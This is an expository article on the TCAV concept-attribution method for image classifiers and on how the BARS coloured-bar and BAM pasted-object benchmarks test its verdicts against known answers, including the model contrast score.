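# Testing concept activation vectors against a known answer: the BARS and BAM image benchmarks

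## What is TCAV, and what would make its verdict right or wrong?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for estimating how strongly a trained image classifier depends on a property that a person can name, such as "striped" or "red". For one property and one class, such as stripes and zebras, it gives a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that moving the network's internal state slightly in the direction of stripes raises its output for "zebra" on nearly every zebra picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and much later work on concept-based explanation builds on it.

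Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used classifiers and found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender among its labels. Anyone deciding whether to retrain a classifier because of that result needs to know whether it is true of the network, but with ordinary photographs there is no known answer to check it against. Researchers have therefore built image sets in which they control what a classifier has to rely on, chiefly BARS (coloured bars) and BAM (objects pasted onto scenes).

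An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. A single activation in the middle of the network rarely corresponds to anything people have a word for. Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation, colour each pixel by how strongly the output reacts to it. A bright patch over the side of a fire engine doesn't show whether the redness, the ladder or the lettering mattered, and each map covers only one picture. TCAV instead gives a number for a whole class and a concept the analyst chooses.

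### From example images to a direction

In TCAV a concept is whatever a set of example images has in common. To test "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set without stripes, usually picked at random. Together they form the probe set. The images need not come from the network's training data, and the network needs no label for stripes. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine for some of their tests, and the tutorial for Captum, a PyTorch library of explanation methods, uses 120.

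The analyst runs every probe image through the unchanged network and records the activations at one layer. In a typical image network, these activations form a block of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels, which the analyst flattens into a single list. Each image is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary in that space, with the striped images on one side and the random ones on the other. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length one. Several kinds of linear classifier work. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original code defaults to a support vector machine, but one can also subtract the average activation of the random images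 from that of the concept images, which is about 46 times faster than fitting a logistic regression. They found that the resulting directions are very similar.

The choice of negative images matters because a CAV separates the concept from whatever those images show. Kim and colleagues also define a relative CAV, which uses images of a contrasting concept instead of random photographs, such as black hair as the contrast to brown hair. The colour CAV in BARS is relative, because every bar is either red or green.

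### Conceptual sensitivity and the share of positive signs

So far the output of the network has played no part. It enters through a derivative. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the part of the network that turns those activations into the logit of class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV of concept $C$. The conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on image $x$ is

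$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the logit changes with each activation, and the dot product picks out the part of that change along the CAV. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the logit. The sensitivity does not measure how much of the concept the image contains. A heavily striped picture can have a sensitivity of zero if more stripes would not change the output. A lecture on the method, the University of Würzburg's *Concept-based Explainable AI*, makes the easy mistake of describing the sensitivity as how much an example activates the concept.

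The sign-based TCAV score is the share of the class's images on which the sensitivity is positive. If the analyst has $N_k$ images of class $k$, and the sensitivity is above zero on $N_k^{+}$ of them, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{N_k^{+}}{N_k} .$$

A toy case shows all the steps. Suppose the chosen layer has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Two red probe images land at (4, 5) and (5, 6), and two images without red at (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line $3a_1 + 4a_2 = 23$ separates them. The direction perpendicular to it is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV for "red" is (0.6, 0.8). Let the rest of the network compute the logit for "fire engine" as $10a_1 - a_1a_2$, a formula chosen only for easy arithmetic. Its gradient is $(10 - a_2, -a_1)$. Five pictures of fire engines then give:

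| Fire engine | Activations | Gradient | Conceptual sensitivity to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 6) | (4, −1) | 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (5, −2) | 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (6, −4) | 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.4 |
| 4 | (5, 3) | (7, −5) | 0.6 × 7 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | (5, −5) | 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −1.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. The fourth picture counts as much as the first, although its sensitivity is only one eighth as large.

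Kim and colleagues chose signs because they make the score easy to read, and noted that magnitudes could also be used. Magnitudes can differ even when the sign-based score is the same. In Captum's zebra tutorial, stripes score a perfect 1.0 at one layer with either of two sets of random photographs, but the average magnitude is 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, give the usual reading of the score. A score near 1 means the concept mostly favours the class, near 0 means it mostly counts against the class, and near 0.5 means it is neutral. They also point out that TCAV counts only strictly positive sensitivities, so a concept with a sensitivity of exactly zero on every image scores 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit every time. This makes it unclear what score TCAV should give a concept the network ignores, which matters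 a good deal for testing the method.

### The significance tests

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random sets. The negative images are drawn at random, so a new draw changes the CAV's direction. In the toy case, turning the CAV two degrees towards the second axis is enough to make the fourth sensitivity negative and lower the score to 0.6. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

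To address this, Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores, with the null hypothesis that the average score is 0.5. The test statistic is the difference between the average and 0.5, divided by the standard error (the standard deviation of the scores over the square root of the number of runs). They halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction), and they discard concepts that fail the test.

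With that many runs, a concept can pass the test even if its average score is only slightly above 0.5. If 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the statistic is about 3.4 and the concept passes easily, though few people would call 0.53 a strong influence.

The plotting function in the code that Kim and colleagues released, `plot_results()`, instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images, using a two-sample t-test with a threshold of 0.05. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, noticed the mismatch with the published description, consulted Kim and colleagues and followed the code.

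The difference matters if the gradients of all zebra pictures point roughly the same way, because a random direction will then agree in sign with nearly all of them or nearly none. Random CAVs then score close to 1 or close to 0, and a concept's score has to differ from that wide spread instead of from a fixed 0.5. Captum's tutorial also uses a two-sample test, but it compares the scores for "striped" with the scores for the random set on the opposite side of the same boundary. These scores mirror each other around 0.5, such as 0.98 and 0.02, so the comparison amounts to testing against 0.5 again, with a statistic inflated by a factor of √2 because the second sample adds no information.

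These tests all guard against chance results from sampling, but not against a direction that comes out the same in every run and that the output is sensitive to for some reason other than the concept.

### Encoded and used

A layer encodes a concept if the concept can be read off its activations, and the network uses the concept if changing it changes the output. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the accuracy of the linear classifier behind the CAV shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivities are supposed to show whether the network uses it.

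Networks encode a lot of information that they do not use. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network on BARS to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, with colour independent of orientation, and it classified every test image correctly. Colour did not help with this task, but they still obtained statistically significant CAVs for red against green from the network's activations. This can happen because colour is present in the input pixels and nothing in the training forces the network to discard it.

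To decide whether a concept is encoded, they resampled the probe set 100 times and trained one CAV on each sample, plus ten more on the same activations with the concept labels shuffled. The concept counts as encoded if the shuffled CAVs match the real one's accuracy less than 5% of the time. This check keeps analysts from testing meaningless directions, but passing it is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

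Researchers who study language models ran into the same problem with probes, the small classifiers they train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties the task did not require. In synthetic data, the models encoded even properties distributed as random noise, at levels well above chance. A year later, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that how well a probe can read a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes this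 warning in its basic description of probing.

TCAV goes further than probing because it uses the gradient of the output. The verdict "this network relies on colour" is right if repainting the bar, with everything else in the picture left alone, changes the output, and wrong if it does not. A positive sensitivity is evidence for that verdict but does not prove it. The derivative describes how the output responds when the activations move along the CAV, and possibly no change to an actual picture would move them that way. Repainting a red bar green may shift the activations in a somewhat different direction, along which the output does not change.

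### Why sensible-looking explanations can be false

Much of the early support for TCAV came from results that agreed with common sense. Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are reassuring, but they compare the explanation with what people believe about zebras, and a network may not recognise zebras the way people do. If a classifier had learned to identify zebras by their outline or the grass behind them, a high score for stripes would be wrong but look just as convincing.

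In an example from TCAV's code repository, reproduced in Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, "striped" and "zigzagged" both pass the significance test for zebras and "dotted" fails. We can't tell from the photographs whether the zigzag result is an error. The network may respond to jagged edges, or the zigzag CAV may pass only because it lies close to the stripe CAV.

Disagreement with an expert is no better a guide to whether TCAV is right. Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from images of the retina. For the mildest grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. Kim and colleagues attributed this to a fault in the network, not in TCAV, because the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. That inference is fair, but it needed evidence about the network's errors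 from outside TCAV.

Kim and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others which found that saliency maps from networks with randomised weights resemble those from trained networks. A saliency map can therefore highlight a sensible part of the picture even when the network has learned nothing.

### The captioned images of 2018

Kim and colleagues published the first test of TCAV against a known answer in the 2018 conference version of their paper. They wrote a caption at the bottom of each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct one, which they called the noise level. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab"; at 30%, about three in ten captions were random. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, up to 100%. Each network could learn to classify by the photograph, the caption or both.

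Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the photograph or the caption. The network must have been using the photograph if its accuracy stayed high, and had depended on the caption if accuracy dropped. They call this an "approximated ground truth". For TCAV, they trained one CAV per class on the photographs and another on captions with the surrounding pixels shuffled.

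The TCAV scores were consistent with the networks' accuracy without captions. For cabs, both that accuracy and the image concept's score were high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks trained with reliable captions depended more on them, and both the accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose as the captions became noisier.

For comparison, 50 people recruited online looked at saliency maps from the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the photograph and the caption had been to the network. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

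This is good evidence that saliency maps mislead untrained viewers, but weaker evidence that TCAV is accurate. One reason is that Kim and colleagues judged the TCAV scores themselves, from a plot, and did not show them to the same 50 people.

The known answer was also less certain than it looks. Accuracy without captions shows whether the photograph is enough for the network to predict the label, but not whether the caption influences the network when present. A network that used both could still score well, and a network could score badly just because all its training images had captions. The answer follows from the design only at 100% noise, because a random word carries no information about the class. At 0% noise, the caption and the photograph predict the label equally well, so the network could rely on either.

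The larger gap is that the experiment doesn't measure error. Kim and colleagues write that TCAV "closely matches" the ground truth, but accuracy and the share of positive derivatives are different quantities on different scales, so a close match can only mean that they rise and fall together. The four networks and the two classes they discuss give eight points of comparison. They don't state what score an ignored caption should receive, or how far a score can be from that value before it counts as wrong. BARS and BAM provide the two things needed to measure error: a concept that is irrelevant because of how the researchers assigned the labels, and a second model, trained on the same pictures, that must use that concept.

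## How are BARS and BAM built, and how is it known what their models rely on?

In both benchmarks, every picture has two properties that vary independently, and researchers train a separate classifier to identify each one. BARS consists of drawings simple enough that a program can change one property without changing anything else. BAM uses photographs, so its concepts are closer to those people want to ask about, but researchers don't control everything in the images.

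### Coloured bars

Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019) introduced the first BARS images in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Each image contains one bar, which is red or green and horizontal or vertical. Its position and width vary. Schrouff and colleagues adopted the program that generates the images, which they describe as noisy black images of 100 by 100 pixels.

In the balanced version, red and green are equally common among the horizontal bars and among the vertical ones. A set of 1,000 pictures would break down like this:

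| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Vertical | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 red bars, 250 are vertical. Someone who knows only that a bar is red will therefore guess its orientation correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing without knowing the colour. Orientation is just as useless for guessing colour. (Goyal and colleagues also drew unbalanced sets, in which colour does hint at orientation, for a separate experiment.)

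Schrouff and colleagues trained two classifiers on these pictures, an orientation model that tells horizontal from vertical and a colour model that tells red from green. They also used the orientation model's activations to compute CAVs for colour. Both models are small networks with three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. At each training step, a random half of the units were switched off. This common technique, called dropout, discourages a network from depending on any single unit. The task is very easy, and neither model made any mistakes on the test pictures after a few passes through the training data.

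### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) wanted to catch explanation methods that give credit to something a model doesn't use, so they needed photographs containing a clearly marked thing that makes no difference to the answer. They first called their benchmark BIM (Benchmark Interpretability Method) and renamed it BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods) a few months later. The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python software, still has a page for each name. PyPI's *BIM* and *BAM* pages list the same folders and the same numbers of pictures, but the *BAM* page cites the paper by a new title, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*.

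The objects come from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose labels mark which pixels belong to which object. The backgrounds come from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs of different types of place. Yang and Kim chose ten kinds of object, including dogs, birds and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, bowling alleys and bamboo forests. They cut out each object along its outline, scaled it to between a third and a half of the scene image, and pasted it at a random position in the scene.

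Yang and Kim made 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 pairs of object and scene, 100,000 in all. The pictures often look odd; for example, a bird may be as large as a bed. They argue that this doesn't matter, because the pasted pixels only have to mark a region.

The counting argument is the same as for the bars. There are 10,000 pictures with a dog, and 1,000 of them show a bedroom, 1,000 a bowling alley, and so on. Let $O$ be the object, $S$ the scene, and $g$ any rule that guesses the scene from the object alone. The rule is right with probability

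$$P(g(O) = S) = \sum_{o} P(O = o)\, P(S = g(o) \mid O = o) = 10 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10},$$

whatever the rule is. Yang and Kim used a random 90% of the pictures for training and kept the rest for testing, so the training set has about 900 pictures of each pair, give or take nine or ten. A network could in principle memorise these small accidental surpluses, but they would gain it a fraction of a percentage point in training and nothing on the test pictures.

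### Same pictures, different labels

Yang and Kim trained two classifiers on this one set, an object model to name the object and a scene model to name the scene. According to PyPI, the folders for the two tasks hold the same 90,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, with different labels. Both classifiers are ResNet50 networks, a standard 50-layer design. They start from the same weights, learned earlier from the large photograph collection ImageNet, and training adjusts all their layers.

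The two models therefore share the same pictures, architecture and starting point, so any systematic difference between them has to come from the labels. If an explanation method scores "dog" as equally important to both, it has missed a difference between them. If the models had been trained on different pictures, a difference in scores could instead arise because the dogs in one set were larger or easier to see. Only one model in the pair needs a given concept, so the method's scores for the two models can be compared without knowing what counts as a high score for that method.

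Test accuracy can establish the first of the two claims, "needs it" and "doesn't", without anyone looking inside the network or editing a picture. The object model names the right object in 91.1% of test pictures. A model that used only the scene would get 10%, so the other 81 points can only come from the pasted pixels. Likewise, a model that ignored the orientation of the bars could not get above 50% on orientation labels.

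Balanced labels give a network no reason to treat the dog as evidence for a bedroom, but they don't stop the dog from affecting the output. Recognising the dog might even help the scene model, because brown fur could look like carpet, and a network that can tell it is fur can disregard it. The network would then be using the dog to classify the scene, even though the dog by itself is not evidence of the scene. Training can also leave small influences uncorrected because they don't reduce accuracy. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model ignores the irrelevant concept.

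### Repainting the bars

Researchers can easily measure the effect of colour in BARS by having a program redraw a bar in the other colour, with the same position and width, and comparing the model's two outputs. Goyal and colleagues did this for every test picture in the balanced set and found an average effect of zero.

Their average keeps the signs of the changes, however. If green paint raised the output for "vertical" on half of the pictures and lowered it by as much on the other half, the average would also be zero, although the colour mattered every time. Schrouff and colleagues closed this gap by ignoring the sign. Write $F(x_{\text{red}})$ for the orientation model's output when the bar in picture $x$ is red, and $F(x_{\text{green}})$ for its output when the same bar is green. Their measure is

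$$G_{\text{colour}} = \mathbb{E}_x \big[\, |F(x_{\text{red}}) - F(x_{\text{green}})| \,\big],$$

the size of the change averaged over the test set. (Their general definition takes the largest change over all pairs of values of a concept, but with two colours there is only one pair.) They obtained 0.0011. The output is a probability between 0 and 1, so repainting a bar typically moves it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

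This is the best evidence in either benchmark that a model ignores a concept, because the picture changes in exactly one respect, cancellation cannot hide an effect, and the result is close to zero. It is not exactly zero, however, and the probability scale may understate the effect. Suppose the model gives a vertical bar a probability of 0.999, and repainting lowers this to 0.9979. The logit falls from 6.91 to 6.16, whereas turning the bar on its side would move it by about 14. In this example, colour has roughly a twentieth of the effect of orientation on the logit, but only about a thousandth on the probability. The real model may be more or less confident than this. The difference between the scales matters because TCAV in its original form differentiates the logit. "The model ignores colour" therefore means that colour doesn't affect the model's decisions, though it may still affect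 the logit slightly.

Schrouff and colleagues report the repainting test only for the orientation model. For the colour model, their evidence is that orientation can hardly be detected in its activations. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept at each layer, and scored each classifier by how often it ranks a random picture with the concept above a random one without it. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

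| Layer | Colour, in the orientation model | Orientation, in the colour model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50.8% |

Each model's own concept scored 100% at every layer. The low scores on the right suggest that the colour model ignores orientation. Its output is a weighted combination of the activations in the last hidden layer, so if turning a bar on its side moved that output consistently in one direction, a linear classifier should have been able to detect the orientation from the same activations.

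The difference between the two columns probably comes from the pictures. Subtracting the sum of a picture's green values from the sum of its red values gives the colour of the bar, and even an untrained layer largely preserves this linear operation. Bars appear in many positions, so a single bright pixel is little evidence of which way the bar runs, and a network has to combine pixels nonlinearly to determine orientation. The orientation model has to learn to do this, but the colour model has no reason to.

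The orientation model is therefore a harder test for an explanation method than the colour model. It encodes colour but doesn't use it, and a method that looks for concepts in activations is most likely to go wrong in that situation. The colour model neither uses orientation nor, for practical purposes, encodes it. Schrouff and colleagues found something similar in BAM. Scenes were easy to read from the activations of both the scene model and the object model, but objects were easy to read only from the deep layers of the object model.

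### Removing the object or the scene

Yang and Kim define an unimportant concept as one whose removal doesn't significantly change the predictions. To remove an object, they went back to the original scene photograph. To remove a scene, they filled everything around the object with grey. These are the accuracies of the two models on the intact pictures and on both kinds of edited picture, from the revised version of the paper of November 2019:

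| Test pictures | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene (intact) | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each model keeps its accuracy when the irrelevant part is removed and drops to chance when only that part remains. Yang and Kim take both results as confirmation that the models rely on the relevant part.

The two results near 10% are much weaker evidence than they look, because any classifier would have produced them. An object model could be so strongly influenced by the scene that it outputs "dog" for every empty bedroom. Objects are spread evenly over bedrooms, so one in ten of those bedrooms used to have a dog in it, and the model scores 10%. A model unaffected by the scene also scores 10%. This is the same counting argument as before, and the test confirms that the labels are balanced but provides no information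 about the network.

That affects how far later work on BAM can rely on Yang and Kim's results. Schrouff and colleagues trained their own BAM models, using ResNet50 and a newer design called EfficientNet-B3, and reached about 91% accuracy on scenes and 80% on objects. They cite Yang and Kim's finding that accuracy drops to chance without the relevant concept as evidence that these models ignore the irrelevant one. But that finding came from different models and, for the reason just given, would have been the same for any model. The object models were wrong on about a fifth of their test pictures, and backgrounds may well have caused some of those errors. Testing the models on objects with grey backgrounds would have shown how often this happened.

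The informative figures in the table, 93.1% and 95.5%, rule out any large dependence on the irrelevant part, but both are higher than the accuracy on intact pictures. The scene model gets a net 150 more of the 10,000 test pictures right once the object is removed, so the object was affecting its answers. The object may have lowered accuracy simply by covering useful parts of the scene, such as the pillow that identifies a bedroom, or its own pixels may have pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The model responds to the object itself only in the second case. Removing the object doesn't show which explanation is right, because it also uncovers the background.

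The first version of the paper, from July 2019, reports the same 94.0% accuracy for intact pictures but 93.6% for scenes without objects, a slight fall where the later version has a slight rise. It also reports that 98.3% of the pictures the scene model classified correctly with the object stayed correct without it. The other 1.7% amount to 1.6 points of accuracy. Since total accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, another 1.2 points' worth of pictures must have gone from wrong to right. Removing the object therefore changed whether the model was right on nearly three pictures in a hundred, although overall accuracy barely changed. For the object model, the same arithmetic gives about five pictures in a hundred when the scene turns grey.

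The July version adds a check based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. Yang and Kim computed it between each model's outputs with and without the irrelevant part. Where the predictions agreed, the median was about 0.00000008 for both models. Where they differed, it was 2.2 for the object model and 1.0 for the scene model. The tiny median is less reassuring than it looks, because grouping pictures by whether the prediction changed puts those with little change together by construction, and because very confident probabilities hide changes in the logits, as they do in BARS.

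Replacing the dog with a backpack of the same size in the same place would be closer to repainting a bar. About the same amount of background would stay hidden, so any change in the scene model's output would come from the object's identity. BAM's construction makes such swaps easy, but Yang and Kim tested only removal.

### A dog in more and more scenes

The paired models give two extremes, a concept that a model must use and one that it has no reason to use. To create cases in between, Yang and Kim made ten more training sets in which the only pasted object is a dog, and varied the share of scene classes that contain it, which they call the commonality, $k$. At $k = 0.1$ the dog appears in every bamboo forest picture and nowhere else. At $k = 0.5$ it appears in all pictures of five scene classes, always including bamboo forest, and at $k = 1$ in all pictures of all ten. They trained one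 scene model for each value of $k$.

A dog narrows down the scene less as it appears in more scene classes. At $k = 0.1$, a dog means the scene could belong to only one class, at $k = 0.5$ to any of five, and at $k = 1$ to any of the ten, so the dog should matter less for recognising a bamboo forest as $k$ increases. Yang and Kim checked this by testing each model on bamboo forests with and without the dog. The last column below, which is not from their work, gives the information, in bits, that the presence or absence of the dog provides about the scene class, assuming classes of equal size.

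| $k$ | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 15 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 75% | 20 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 18 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 93% | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | −1 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 | 0 |

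The decline is abrupt. Up to $k = 0.6$, the models lose between 14 and 21 percentage points of accuracy without the dog, in no clear order, and from $k = 0.7$ they lose practically nothing. PyPI lists a set of 100 bamboo forest pictures without objects. If Yang and Kim measured accuracy on these, one percentage point is one picture, and chance could explain all the variation among the first six rows but could hardly explain the drop after them. With only one model per value of $k$, we can't tell whether the drop would occur in the same place if the models were trained again.

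The ten models effectively form two groups, six that rely on the dog and four that don't. They provide a known answer for comparisons between the groups, but hardly any for comparisons within them. If an explanation method's scores fell steadily from $k = 0.1$ to $k = 0.6$, they would match the design of the training sets more closely than the behaviour of the models.

The information column shows why the dog's importance can't be worked out from $k$ alone: the dog's absence is also a clue. For every $k$ below 1, all bamboo forests in the training set contain a dog and some other scenes don't, so a training picture without a dog is never a bamboo forest. Counting both presence and absence, the information is $-k \log_2 k - (1-k) \log_2 (1-k)$, which is the same at 0.9 as at 0.1. At $k = 0.9$ only one class has no dogs, so a network that made full use of this clue would assign every picture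 without a dog to that class, including every bamboo forest without a dog. The actual network classified 93% of those bamboo forests correctly, so it made no visible use of the clue there, presumably because the scenes were easy enough to recognise without it. The measured drop in accuracy is therefore a better reference than $k$, since a concept can be informative in the training data and still not matter to the trained model.

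The graded sets also leave some doubt about what their models learned to use, because the scene classes without the dog have no pasted object at all. A network trained at $k = 0.1$ could recognise the dog or just detect the sharp edge of a cut-out. Deleting the dog removes both clues, so we can't tell from the 19-point drop which one the network used. Replacing the dog in the bamboo forest with a pasted backpack would distinguish them. The main BAM set doesn't have this problem because every picture in it contains a pasted object.

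### What real photographs leave uncertain

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, considered BAM for their study of concept activation vectors but decided against it. They wanted a dataset that could show whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses the concept for its prediction, and how it represents correlated concepts. They credit BAM with using real images and complex concepts such as "dog" and "bedroom", but argue that it gives no insight into the last two questions, because with real images it is hard to establish how a concept relates to the predicted class or how similar two concepts are. They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which a model has to use the right concepts to be accurate.

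For example, the scene model classifies bedrooms correctly, but we don't know whether it relies on beds, curtains, soft lighting or a mixture. If TCAV gave the concept "bed" a low score for that model, we could not use BAM to check whether the score was wrong. This problem doesn't arise with the bars, because the label depends on their orientation and the picture contains nothing else the model could use.

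Yang and Kim can reply that they claim to know only that a concept matters more to one model than to the other, hence the word "relative" in their revised title. This claim doesn't depend on which features of a dog the object model recognises, or on whether the dog has exactly zero influence on the scene model. The model contrast score, which subtracts a concept's score in one model from its score in the other, relies on this comparison.

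There is strong evidence that the object model relies on the object more than the scene model does. Removing the object lowers the object model's accuracy by 81 points. It changes the scene model's accuracy by 1.5 points or less, and even counting pictures that changed in either direction, the July figures come to about three in a hundred. A moderate error in any of these numbers would not change which model relies on the object more. So I think Nicolson and colleagues are too strict on their second question, because BAM does show which of two models uses the object more.

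 Their third question is a different matter, because a comparison between two models cannot answer it.

Removing an object tests the influence of particular pixels, but a CAV may represent more than the object. Birds often sit among leaves, and a cut-out bird can have a texture much like foliage. If the CAV for "bird" points partly towards foliage, moving along it could raise the scene model's output for "bamboo forest" even though adding or deleting a bird changes nothing. By BAM's standard, a high score for "bird" would be an error, but it would partly reflect the network's real use of foliage, mislabelled as "bird". Nobody knows how much the two concepts overlap in these photographs. Red and vertical have no such overlap, so it cannot explain cases where TCAV credits the wrong concept in BARS.

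## How is an explanation scored against the known answer?

BAM's object model relies on the pasted object more than its scene model does, so an explanation method should give the object more credit in the object model. The model contrast score (MCS) measures how much more. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, define it as a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1, X_{\text{corr}}) - G_c(f_2, X_{\text{corr}}).$$

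Here $f_1$ is the model that needs concept $c$, $f_2$ is the model that doesn't, and $X_{\text{corr}}$ contains only pictures that the model classifies correctly, so that the model's mistakes don't count against the explanation. $G_c$ is the credit the method gives the concept, between 0 and 1. For a saliency map, it is the average brightness of the pixels inside the object's outline, then averaged over the pictures. TCAV produces one number per concept, so its score serves as $G_c$.

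### Why subtract?

MCS compares the dog's scores in both models because a low score in the scene model alone doesn't show that a method works. Yang and Kim point out that a useless method that scores everything zero would perfectly pass a test that used only the scene model. Its MCS of 0 shows that it doesn't distinguish the two models. Methods also use different scales, so 0.3 may be a low score for one and a high score for another. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels any credit a method gives the dog in both.

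The comparison also works without editing any pictures. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, contrast it with tests that mask parts of an image, which may produce pictures unlike anything the model has seen. The drawback they name is that MCS covers only BAM's concepts and models. (Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect, CaCE, is a different yardstick, based on switching the concept in the picture itself.)

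Subtraction cancels an offset shared by both scores, but the MCS still depends on the scale of a method's scores. Doubling all the scores doubles the MCS, although the method distinguishes the models no better than before. This problem appears in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020), which used an enlarged BAM with 53 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene. In its ResNet50 models, the saliency method Grad-CAM gave the object 0.754 in the object model and 0.261 in the scene model, for an MCS of 0.492. Contrastive excitation backpropagation gave 0.293 and 0.025, for an MCS of 0.268. Grad-CAM has the higher MCS, but its score for the object is only about three times as high in the object model as in the scene model, while the score from contrastive excitation backpropagation is nearly twelve times as high.

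Li and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the share of each map's total brightness that falls on the object. By that measure, Grad-CAM came last of five methods on ResNet50 and its rival came first. They attributed Grad-CAM's drop to its coarse maps, which spill over the object's edges, so the new measure also penalises low resolution. The measure has no obvious counterpart for TCAV, which doesn't divide a total among pixels.

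### How Yang and Kim apply it to TCAV

To learn a CAV for "dog", Yang and Kim use 100 scenes with dogs pasted on them and 100 scenes with nothing pasted on them. The resulting direction may therefore partly represent "pasted object" as well as "dog". They compute a TCAV score after each block of the network and at the logits, discard the layers that fail a t-test at the 0.01 level, and average the remaining scores.

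Discarding layers can distort the score of an irrelevant concept. The dog should score about 0.5 in the scene model, but if the test compares scores with 0.5, as Kim and colleagues describe, a layer with that score fails and is discarded. Suppose the dog scores 0.5 at four layers and 0.9 at the fifth. The average over all five is 0.58, but only the fifth passes, so the final score is 0.9. The appendix describing the procedure doesn't cover the case where no layer passes.

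Yang and Kim also use MCS on the graded sets, in which a dog appears in one to ten of the scene classes. They use the model trained with dogs in all ten classes as a baseline, subtract the dog's score in it from the dog's score in each of the other models, and correlate the differences with the accuracy each model loses when the dog is removed. A high correlation is easy to get because six of these models rely on the dog and four don't. A method would reach 0.97 if it gave the six models one score and the four a lower one, and 0.87 if its scores fell in equal steps across all ten.

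### The ideal score is 0.5

Schrouff and colleagues restated MCS for TCAV in 2021. They kept the restriction to correctly classified images and specified which class the score refers to in each model:

$$\mathrm{MCS}_C = \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,C}(F_1) - \max_k \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}(F_2).$$

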